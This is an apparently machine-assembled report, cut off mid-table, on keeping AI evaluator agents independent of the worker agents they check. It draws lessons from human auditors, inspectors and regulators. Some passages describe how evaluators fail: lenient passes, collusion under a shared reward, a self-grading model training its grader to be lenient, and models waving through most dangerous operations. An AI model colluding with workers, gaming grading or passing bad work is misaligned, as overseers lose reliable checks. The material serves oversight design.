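# Keeping AI evaluator agents separate from the agents they check

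## What separates an evaluator agent from the agents it checks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as reading files, running code, sending messages or moving money. Companies often run several agents together and give some of them the job of judging the rest. In this report, a worker is an agent that does the work, and an evaluator is an agent that judges a worker's output or conduct. The research literature also uses the terms monitor, judge, critic, validator and verifier, which mostly mean the same thing. An evaluator's verdict is whatever it returns, whether a score, a pass or fail, or a written report. People who build these systems have to decide whether to let an evaluator do any of the work or permanently bar it from doing so. They also have to decide what else to keep separate, because an evaluator that does none of the work can still judge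 it poorly.

Long before language models, software engineering textbooks advised programmers against testing their own programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) notes that standards for critical software also require checkers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Agent builders have been slower to separate building from checking. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in the dominant frameworks, a step ends when the agent declares in its own output that it has finished. The paper cites software for running agents that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as the worker's own declaration and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

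### One refund, checked two ways

An online shop might handle refunds with three agents. A drafting agent reads a customer's complaint and proposes a refund, a checking agent compares the proposal with the order record and the shop's refund policy, and a sending agent pays the refund. A fixed arrangement like this, in which agents pass work and verdicts to one another, is a pipeline. Suppose a customer paid $60 for a kettle and $8 for delivery, and the kettle arrived cracked. The policy refunds the price of the goods but not the delivery charge. The drafter proposes $76 because it added the delivery charge twice. The checker rejects the draft and explains why, the drafter changes the figure to $60, the checker approves it, and the sender pays. Two agents have worked on the final figure, and the pipeline's record shows that the drafter made a mistake.

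Suppose the checker can also correct refunds itself. It notices that $76 is wrong, misreads the policy as covering delivery once, changes the amount to $68 and passes it. Nobody else has checked the new amount. If the shop asks the same checker to review the day's refunds that evening, it will review its own figure using the same misreading of the policy. The record may also show a passed refund instead of a failed draft, so the people who maintain the drafter won't notice that it counted the delivery charge twice. A busy shop will still want the checker to make corrections, because that is quicker and the corrections would be right on most days.

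Sion and April's rule, "Verify, do not repair", bars an evaluator from fixing the work it checks. They reason that an evaluator that repairs the work becomes a second builder and takes on the builder's incentives. In their design for software, the evaluator reports a case in which the program fails, what the program did, and which requirement it broke, but never a fix. Verifying and repairing can be hard to separate, though. If the checker's fail message reads "the amount should be $68" and the drafter copies the figure, the checker has corrected the refund without editing it.

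### To report, to block, to act

An evaluator that can only report writes a verdict, and whoever reads it decides what to do. If an evaluator can block, its verdict controls a gate, which lets an action through or stops it, so a fail prevents the sending agent from paying. An evaluator that can act can change things other than the verdict, for example by rewriting the amount, calling the payment tool, or raising the drafter's spending limit. A rule against acting still allows reporting and blocking.

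Even a bare report is hard to get right. Bhardwaj and colleagues let their checkers pass a draft, reject it, or report that they could not form an opinion. They reserve the third answer for failures of the checker's own equipment, such as a missing policy file. An empty draft counts as a reject. Otherwise a worker could avoid judgement by submitting nothing, and some checks would even pass the empty draft. For example, a draft with no refund amount cannot violate a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the goods. In a catalogue of their own checkers, which had shipped and passed review, they found 47 with this fault.

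Blocking also does damage when the evaluator is wrong. Sion and April used an evaluator's tests as a release gate on 15 correct programs, and the gate blocked 14. A defect in the software that ran the tests caused 6 of those blocks, but the gate still blocked the other 8 after the researchers ran the affected tests properly. For the shop, similar errors would leave customers waiting for money it owes them.

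A designer can limit what a bad evaluator lets through by requiring its approval but never treating that approval as enough. Suppose the shop pays a refund only if both a fixed rule and the evaluator pass it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding the evaluator then cannot increase the number of bad refunds, however poor its judgement, because every refund that passes both checks would have passed the rule alone. A bad evaluator can still block good refunds. A rule capping refunds at the price of the goods would have caught the $68, whichever agent wrote it, but could not have checked whether the kettle was really cracked.

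### Four things to keep apart

The operator of a pipeline can separate evaluator from worker in their permissions, their context, their base model and their incentives.

Permissions determine what each agent can read and change. The checker should not have access to the payment tool, and the drafter must not be able to edit the checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues' definition of independence requires that the worker and checker be distinct components, that the checker not receive the worker's account of its own work, and that the checker's code sit where the worker cannot write. Sion and April add that the worker's side must not start, configure or shut down the evaluator. If a drafter could choose among several checkers, it could get a favorable result without tampering with any of them.

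Context is the text a model has before it when it answers, including its own earlier turns. An evaluator that reads the drafter's whole conversation also reads the drafter's reasons for thinking $76 is correct, and may be persuaded by them. Starting the evaluator in a new conversation only partly solves this, because it also needs evidence that the agent it is checking did not select. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that even a human reviewer may see only a compressed summary that the acting agent wrote. Operators can also withhold material on purpose. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes two agents that check the same document. One gets the draft and its sources, while the other, the critic, gets only the draft and the assignment. The critic has no tool for fetching the sources, so the separation doesn't depend on anyone enforcing a rule.

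The base model is the trained language model an agent runs on. An evaluator and the agent it checks may have separate permissions and separate conversations but still run on the same base model. If so, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance.

An agent's incentives come from what the operator rewards, in training or in use. If the shop tunes both agents to close complaints quickly, passing a draft helps the checker meet its target as well as the drafter. Sion and April make the same point about software, where an evaluator rewarded when the release goes through has the same incentive as the builder.

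An evaluator can be separate from the agent it checks in some of these respects but not others. The AI company Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and later put a second agent, Seymour Cash, over it as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash had its own role and authority, but it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to this. The two agents also chatted through the night, so their contexts were hardly separate. Anthropic changed much else in the same months, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise in refunds came from the shared model. But barring Cash from acting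 would not have prevented the lenient approvals, because Cash only had to approve what Claudius requested.

Sion and April instead kept the base model the same and changed the context. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and its own tests for them. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% on average. Tests from an evaluator on the same model, starting in a fresh context, caught 95.4%, and tests from an evaluator on another provider's model, GPT-5.5, caught 85.1%. A fresh context therefore seemed to help, while switching models did not. I would treat this result with caution because the fresh evaluator used a median of about 126,000 additional tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) on each service. The builder's tests received no such extra effort, and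 the GPT-5.5 evaluator used little more than half as many tokens. The experiment also included only one model from each provider, so it cannot distinguish the effect of changing providers from a difference in the models' skill.

### Five threats from the accountants' code

Accountants have put a lot of effort into naming the ways a checker can lose independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) groups them into five threats in its international code of ethics. The examples in the right-hand column apply these threats to the refund pipeline.

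| Threat | What it means for an accountant | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement | The shop scores the checker on complaints closed per hour, and a pass closes a complaint sooner than a fail |
| Self-review | The accountant fails to evaluate properly earlier work, their own or a colleague's, on which the present judgement relies | The checker reviews a refund whose amount it corrected that morning |
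| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position until objectivity suffers | The checker argues the shop's side in a dispute and then judges whether the refund was right |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting | After hundreds of sound drafts in one conversation, the checker passes the next one on weaker evidence |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The drafter's message warns that the shop replaces checkers that fail too many drafts |

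The last row applies if a language model's verdict shifts when a threat appears in the context, whether or not the model can feel pressure. One situation can raise several threats at once. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, describes a hypothetical accounting director who finds unexplained payments behind the chief executive's plan for a new market. The director's team would receive bonuses if the plan succeeds and may lose jobs if earnings do not recover, and the director may have helped to draw up the plan.

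IESBA asks accountants to evaluate most threats and reduce them to an acceptable level, for instance by having someone else review the work. But it bars an audit firm from taking on a management responsibility for a company it audits, because doing so creates self-review, self-interest and familiarity threats. Its examples of management responsibilities include authorising transactions and deciding which of the firm's own recommendations to carry out. The firm may still give advice if the company's managers make the decisions, though IESBA warns that advice can also create a self-review threat. The fail message that contains the replacement amount raises the same difficulty.

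The rule against auditors doing management work for the companies they audit is the nearest human model for barring an evaluator agent from acting, though it is stricter in one way and looser in another. It is stricter because a checker whose pass releases a payment comes very close to authorising a transaction, so even the power to block would break the auditor's rule. It is looser because it applies only to the client being audited, for the length of the audit and the period that the accounts cover. The same firm may do management work for a company it does not audit, much as one base model might check refunds in one shop and draft them in another. In July 2026, IESBA (2026) announced staff guidance for accountants on how new technologies may create or amplify these threats, with a publication on AI to follow.

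### The argument for a permanent bar

The case for barring evaluators from acting, with no exceptions while the system runs, needs four premises.

1. An evaluator that acts will come to judge its own work.
2. The power to act gives an evaluator a stake in the verdict, or the means to serve a bias it already has.
3. If anyone can lift the bar, someone will lift it under pressure.
4. Someone else can act on the evaluator's verdicts in time.

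If all four hold, letting an evaluator act costs something in trust and buys nothing that another agent or person could not supply.

The premise about self-review follows almost directly from the shop having only one checker, since no other checker can review the refunds it corrects. A larger pipeline could send every corrected refund to a different evaluator. The premise would then fail, unless a second copy of the same model counts as the same judge. IESBA takes a strict view for people and treats reviewing a colleague's work at the same firm as self-review. Whether this view should extend to copies of a model needs to be tested by experiment. So does the related self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate the same action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

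The premise about stakes and means makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. A checker that corrects refunds acquires a stake only if its training or scoring rewards it for having been right. The claim about means is easier to grant, since a lenient evaluator that can only write reports will produce lenient reports, but one that can pay can turn its leniency into payments. Yet Seymour Cash is a warning against expecting much from a ban on evaluators taking action. If a gate or a worker obeys every pass, the evaluator can serve a bias through its verdict alone.

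In the weeks after Christmas, when the shop has a thousand complaints waiting, someone may propose letting the evaluator fix small errors until the backlog clears. Whether operators give in to that kind of pressure is better tested by looking at human institutions than at a language model. But operators can only lift a restriction that exists, and an instruction in a prompt hardly counts as one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that three language models told to demand approval before dangerous operations let 78.1% of them through. A technical limit that nobody can lift has a different drawback, because it still applies when the evaluator is the only component in a position to stop a fraud.

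In practice, the whole argument depends on when the evaluator checks. If a payment is held until the evaluator gives its verdict, the customer has to wait, but someone else nearly always has time to act before the money has gone. Shi and DiFranzo therefore put the decisive check before a purchase, cancellation or refund, since a mistaken refund may need compensation while a mistaken shopping cart needs only an edit. The hard case is a sending agent that has begun to pay every refund twice. A report that a manager reads the next morning comes too late. A gate that halts payments after a failed verdict would stop them, and a rule against the evaluator acting allows such a gate, but someone has to build it beforehand.

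The cases that follow test these premises, first among human auditors and inspectors and then among language models.

### What published documents show

The closest thing to a count of existing systems that keep their evaluators separate is a review Shi and DiFranzo published in August 2026. It covers 63 public documents about agents that act, of which 46 are research papers and 17 are other items such as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents that describe in considerable detail how the agents run, so the sample should, if anything, make the field look better than it is.

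One coder read each document and used five codes to record whether it showed certain functions. "Present" required explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function did. "Partial" meant that the document showed a mechanism but did not fully specify its role, and "unclear" meant that the document supported no stronger inference. "Absent" meant that the document explicitly left out a function that applied, and "not applicable" covered the remaining cases. A document counted as showing an independent validator only if it gave evidence that the checker was separate from the component that produced the action, or that it used a meaningfully different source of evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

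Four of the 63 documents clearly met the test. The coder marked 36 as partial, 20 as unclear, 2 as absent and 1 as not applicable. By comparison, 40 documents clearly showed which tools the agents used, and 37 clearly showed records of what the agents did. Many of the documents mentioned critics, judges, reviews or guardrails, but Shi and DiFranzo found that they lacked a visible separation between the checker and the agent it checked.

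The figure of four out of 63 counts documents rather than systems. A company may run an independent evaluator and never write about it, and several documents may describe related systems. A single coder classified the documents, with no second reader for comparison, which matters most for the boundary between "partial" and "unclear". The coding rule also accepts separation of either components or evidence, so a reader can't tell from a "present" rating which of the two a system has, let alone whether the base models or incentives differ. Shi and DiFranzo want future documents to state who or what validates, which evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from the worker's, and what happens when a check fails. A shop could report all of this and still have a checker that rewrites refunds.

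## How payment and repeat visits change factory audits

A factory auditor takes measurements, questions staff and writes a report, and someone else decides what to do about it. Factory auditors therefore already work under the rule proposed for AI evaluators, that an evaluator may report what it finds but not act on it. Two large studies show how far auditors' verdicts can be trusted when the factory pays for the audit or when the same auditor keeps coming back.

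### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of outside environmental audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. A team from the firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, recommended improvements, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board, but not the auditor, could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

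The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. They had little reason to, since a plant could shop around for a favorable report and a reputation for leniency brought in clients.

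### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed audit and left the other 240 under the existing system.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
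| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, set in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None that affect the auditor | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, which the researchers called backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had no clients among these plants to please. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

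Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just under the limit

The pattern is clearest for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in chimney smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In ordinary audits, 73% of readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% exceeded it. In backchecks of ordinary plants, 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% exceeded the limit. If the cluster in the audits had come from plants cleaning up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have found it too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a compliant reading without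 measuring anything.

Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut these false passes by about 80%. For particulates, 39% of readings in reformed audits still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the reformed system, so better auditors joining the scheme do not explain the improvement. This also counts against the idea that extra income made auditors more honest in general, since a firm had that income whichever system it was working under.

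About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including the roughly three in ten that had not filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Using standard deviations let the researchers average pollutants measured on different scales. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

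The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The Board's record of penalties suggests why those plants acted. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. So auditors who could only write reports changed what some plants did, because a regulator was willing to act on the worst reports.

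### Which change did the work

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part of the reform caused any of these effects. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work. Even with backchecks, if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired again the next year. And if auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of measuring.

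There is weaker evidence about two of the elements, pay for accuracy and backchecks. When pay for accuracy began, the readings that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at ordinary plants. But the new pay started at all the reformed plants at the same time, so anything else that changed for them at the start of that year could have contributed. Pay for accuracy also can't explain the whole difference, because auditors were already reporting higher pollution at reformed plants in the first year, before it began. Auditors at ordinary plants reported more accurately if they had recently been backchecked, presumably because they now expected more backchecks.

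The auditors had no power over a plant under either system, yet their rate of false passes went from high to low after the changes. A ban on running plants had not protected the ordinary audits from whatever corrupted them.

### Who pays, and who has been before

Retailers and clothing brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, which could include blocked fire exits, unpaid wages or child labor.

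When the factory or a middleman paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, or about 0.6 fewer per audit. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so the difference is unlikely to come from factories with good records volunteering to pay. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or about 0.3 fewer per audit.

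Teams with more training and experience, by contrast, reported more violations. Each additional course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations per audit, or about one more for every seven courses. The predicted count also rose from 6.1 when the team's longest-serving member had two years at the company to 6.7 when that member had six, and then levelled off. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. Auditing experience therefore seems to have helped auditors find more violations, although they reported fewer at factories they had visited before.

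### Had the factories simply improved?

A returning auditor might report fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. The average number of reported violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit in the data to 6.6 at its second and 5.4 at its third. Since a returning auditor never appears at a first audit, simply comparing returning auditors with new ones would make this decline look like leniency.

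Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself, adjusting for how many audits it had already had and for follow-up audits, which concentrate on problems found earlier and so tend to report fewer violations. The 4% gap is what remained after these adjustments. It could still be misleading if the company tended to send auditors back to factories that were improving unusually fast. Managers at the company said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes this less likely, but unlike in Gujarat, the assignments were not random.

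The gap for returning auditors is also fragile. Short and colleagues repeated the analysis on four narrower sets of audits and called their results robust, which is fair for the payment gap but overstates the evidence on returning auditors. When they excluded either audits done by a single person or each factory's first audit, the gap for returning auditors shrank to just under 3% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Excluding first audits is the more important check because it compares returning auditors only with newcomers at factories that had also been audited before. The payment gap held in all four checks, at between 6% and 9%.

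Short and colleagues had no backchecks, so for both gaps they know how many violations auditors reported but not how many there were. A returning auditor may look only where the problems were last time, may have become friendly with the managers, or may have stopped reporting trivial faults. The first two would make the audit worse, but the third might not.

In a summary of *Monitoring the Monitors*, an earlier version of the work, Short, Toffel and Hugill take the findings as support for rotating auditors and for not letting factories pay them. Experience in Gujarat suggests that rotation is the weaker remedy. The same firm could audit a plant there for only three years, but a firm that lost one plant to the limit still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next.

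### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal the following year), the economist Jean Tirole models why a checker with no part in the work would cover for the people who do it. A principal hires an agent to work and a supervisor to watch the agent. In an AI pipeline, the agent corresponds to the worker and the supervisor to the evaluator. In Tirole's example, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who can otherwise see only that parts have arrived.

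If the principal can observe every payment between the supervisor and the agent, a supervisor on a flat wage gains nothing by lying, so the principal can trust the report and cut the agent's pay when it shows many faults. If the two can exchange favors secretly, the agent will give something to have faults hidden, and a supervisor on a flat wage loses nothing by agreeing. In the simplest version of the model, the reports then become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor at all. The supervisor becomes useful again if the principal can observe something else connected with quality, as the backchecks allowed in Gujarat, and tie the supervisor's pay to it.

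An agent and its supervisor can both gain from a bribe when the supervisor's silence is worth more to the agent than it costs the supervisor. Suppose a plant is over its pollution limit, and an honest report would bring a $1,000 fine. The auditor gets the same fee whatever the report says. Silence saves the plant $1,000 and costs the auditor nothing, so any secret payment under $1,000 leaves both better off. If the regulator offers the auditor a $200 bonus for correctly reporting a violation, the auditor will want more than $200 to stay silent, but the plant can easily pay that.

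Now suppose the regulator also rechecks one audit in five. If a recheck exposes a false pass, the plant pays its fine and the auditor loses future work worth $2,000. The auditor's silence now saves the plant the fine only four times in five, so it is worth $800 on average. It costs the auditor $600 on average: the $200 bonus, plus a one-in-five chance of losing $2,000. A payment of $700 would still benefit both sides. But if the auditor stands to lose $4,000 of future work, silence costs $1,000 on average, which is more than the plant would pay. With these figures, no payment benefits both sides once the auditor has more than $3,000 to lose.

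The regulator can also make the favor harder to deliver. Suppose the plant can't risk handing over cash and can offer only favors worth half as much to the auditor as they cost the plant. The plant's $800 then buys favors worth at most $400 to the auditor, which is too little even for the auditor with $2,000 at stake.

In ordinary audits in Gujarat, a plant could openly reward a lenient auditor by hiring the firm again, so it didn't need to make secret payments. Random assignment and payment from a central pool removed that reward, while the backchecks and the better fee gave auditors something to lose. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop monitoring altogether. This fits the audits that sold for less than the cost of measuring.

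Tirole argues that long relationships help enforce these bargains, and he sees this as one reason governments keep corps of officials who move from post to post. The same concern applies to public inspectors stationed at a single site.

Tirole's supervisor, like the auditors in both studies, does none of the productive work. Their stake in the verdict comes from pay, so barring them from doing anything but judging would not remove it. Such a bar can still prevent one kind of pay. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which private checkers were more lenient when they had other profitable services to sell to the client. An evaluator that only judges has no other services to sell.

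### What could take the place of pay for an AI evaluator

Instead of a fee, a language model may receive a reward, a score its developer uses in training to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the online shop from the refund example trains its drafting agent and its checking agent on one shared score, with a point for every refund that passes. A false pass scores as much as a correct one, so training will tend to make the checker lenient. This can happen without either agent proposing a bargain or even representing the other's interests. In Tirole's model the agent has to find a way to pay the supervisor, but here the operator's scoring already rewards both agents for a false pass.

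*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines an extreme case in which one model writes answers and grades them, and training for both jobs changes the same parameters. If the grader is separate and fixed, the writer can raise its score only by producing more of the answers that the grader already rates highly. If the two share parameters, the score can also rise because the grader has become more lenient, and ordinary training does not favor real improvement over leniency. When the researchers trained a model this way without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by roughly 19 points over 400 training steps. The shared reward may not be the only cause. The researchers also warn that such a grader may be most overconfident about the answers that the writer produces most easily, which is a problem of shared errors rather than incentives.

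Gujarat's second-year remedy of paying auditors for accuracy has a counterpart in AI training. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and to score solutions between 0 and 1, and rewards a score only when it is within 0.2 of the truth, so a lenient score for a wrong solution earns nothing. But the paper notes that a model that practises scoring on pairs of wrong solutions may start to write empty or obviously wrong ones, because these are easy to score correctly. The Gujarat auditors could not improve their accuracy this way, since they had no control over how much a plant polluted. Keeping the evaluator out of the work does help here, because a reward for accuracy is safer when the evaluator can't choose what it judges.

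A similar gap appears when two agents judge each other. *PROVE* (2026) studies collusion with a set-up in which each agent receives 10 points if its verdict on the other's task is correct, and 10 more if the other's verdict on its own task is correct. Neither gains from a false pass, so neither has a reason to get the other to hide a failure. But the points don't depend on solving the task, so two agents that both fail and correctly reject each other's work earn full marks. The instructions also require each agent to base its verdict on the other's complete log, but the agents earn the same points if they skip the logs and truthfully tell each other whether they succeeded.

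Training one model both to answer and to check answers is not always harmful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers made it about as good at answering as ordinary training did, and its written reasoning was better. When the researchers trained for both jobs, they kept the objectives separate. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) also rewards answers and checks as distinct tasks, although it updates the model on both in the same step. What the model is rewarded for in each job seems to matter more than whether it trains on both together.

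These experiments provide little evidence about two separate agents with a common incentive. Apart from *PROVE*, they train a single model in both roles, which mixes the effect of a shared reward with the effect of shared parameters. In a closer test, modeled on the Gujarat experiment, researchers could train some copies of one evaluator on the worker's score and others on agreement with independent rechecks, then compare all their verdicts with the truth.

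The shop can adopt parts of the reform before that test is done. It can prevent the drafter from choosing the checker, and it can score the checker against a random sample of refunds that a person has re-examined, never on how many refunds it passes. In Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five, combined with the other changes, was enough to change what auditors reported.

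## Public inspectors who may not run what they inspect

Factory auditors stay out of the work they check because nobody hires them to do it. For several public bodies, the US Congress has written a similar separation into law. An inspector general's office may not run the programs it audits, accident investigators may not regulate, and the nuclear regulator may not promote nuclear power. These rules are about fifty years old, so we can see how they have fared under pressure.

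### The ban in the Inspector General Act

An inspector general leads a government department's internal office for auditing its work and investigating fraud and waste. The U.S. Congress's Inspector General Act (*Public Law 95-452*, 1978) put an inspector general in each of 12 departments and agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2023, since updated) counts 70 today.

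Section 422 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* lets the head of a department transfer other duties to the inspector general if they are "properly related" to the office's functions, but Congress excluded "program operating responsibilities". So the secretary of agriculture can't ask the inspector general to run crop insurance for a few months, even if the office would do it well. The Senate committee that handled the bill wanted an official with no policy duties that might conflict with the audits or take time from them.

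Courts later gave a reason closer to the accountants' self-review threat. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to let the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays railroad workers' pensions, carry out routine audits of a railroad's payroll taxes. Checking those taxes was ordinary government work, and the judges reasoned that an inspector general who took it over could no longer judge it independently. In 2001 another appeals court ruled against the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose staff had seized trucking companies' records while checking whether drivers had exceeded their legal hours. Both offices had only been inspecting, but when inspection is the agency's own job, an inspector general who does it is running the agency's program.

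The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had its own inspector general since April 1989 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). In one audit, the inspector general's office examined how the NRC uses lessons from past operation when it inspects plants' emergency diesel generators. The office assessed the inspection program and left inspecting the generators to the NRC. It reported to Congress that the practice was effective but the guidance was outdated, and it made seven recommendations (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

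Inspectors general keep considerable powers, though they cannot carry out their own recommendations. They can subpoena documents and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, and in most departments the head may not stop an audit. The head must pass an inspector general's report of an especially serious problem to Congress within seven days. Under the U.S. Code, the office also sends its recommendations to any member of Congress who asks, and posts them online within three days of giving the final version to the head.

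### Investigators who cannot write the rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress set it up in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, then cut those ties in a 1974 law because an investigation may have to criticize the department. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of that department, writes aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft. If the FAA also led crash investigations, it would sometimes be judging its own decision to certify an aircraft. The NTSB therefore determines the probable cause and recommends changes. When a recommendation is addressed to the department, the secretary of transportation must respond within 90 days but may refuse to adopt it.

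By its own count, the NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and recipients have adopted about four in five. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but a revised checklist counts as much as a new braking system, and the figure doesn't reflect how long adoption took.

Some recommendations take effect almost at once. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB recommended closing a stretch of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using certain runways, and the FAA restricted it within days. But the FAA already had records of thousands of close passes between helicopters and airliners near the airport, and had not acted on them.

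Other recommendations take decades to be adopted. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut, the NTSB called for automatic controls that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020. The NTSB counts more than 300 deaths over those years in accidents that the controls could have prevented. The railroad regulator had objected that the system would cost far more than the accidents it prevented, and the NTSB did not have to pay for it. An evaluator that only makes recommendations can ask for too much because it doesn't have to carry them out, so people who refuse are not always ignoring good advice.

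### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow, and at public hearings engineers from its own laboratories questioned the emergency cooling systems it was approving. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and split its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the other agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

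Besides reporting what it finds, the NRC grants licenses, fines companies and can order a plant to shut down. Congress took away its reason to go easy on the industry but left it these powers, which suggests that lawmakers saw the conflicting goal as the problem.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission found that the old agency's promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old agency.

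The goal has since returned in new directives to the NRC. The Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* explains that a 2025 presidential order directs the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy alongside safety, and that a 2024 law requires it not to limit nuclear deployment unnecessarily. Weighing benefits is not necessarily promotion, since a rule that prevents every plant from opening also does harm. But the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reports in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that recent reforms cut direct inspection hours by about 40%. The NRC's instructions to staff describe its resources as shifting "from oversight to licensing". The two agencies that Congress created by the split remain legally separate.

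### Inspectors who live beside the plant

Before 1978, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors traveled to nuclear plants from regional offices. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983) that they spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records. In 1978 the NRC began to station resident inspectors at the plants full-time. These inspectors live nearby and check how the company runs the plant, but they do not run it. The NRC told Congress that they walk through the plant without an escort and fetch documents themselves.

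Congress worried from the start that daily contact would make Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors too sympathetic to the company they inspected, a risk accountants call the familiarity threat. The NRC's main safeguard was to limit how long inspectors could stay at one plant, and it has changed that limit repeatedly.

| Date | Longest normal stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
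| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and costly moves |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning about lost experience |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
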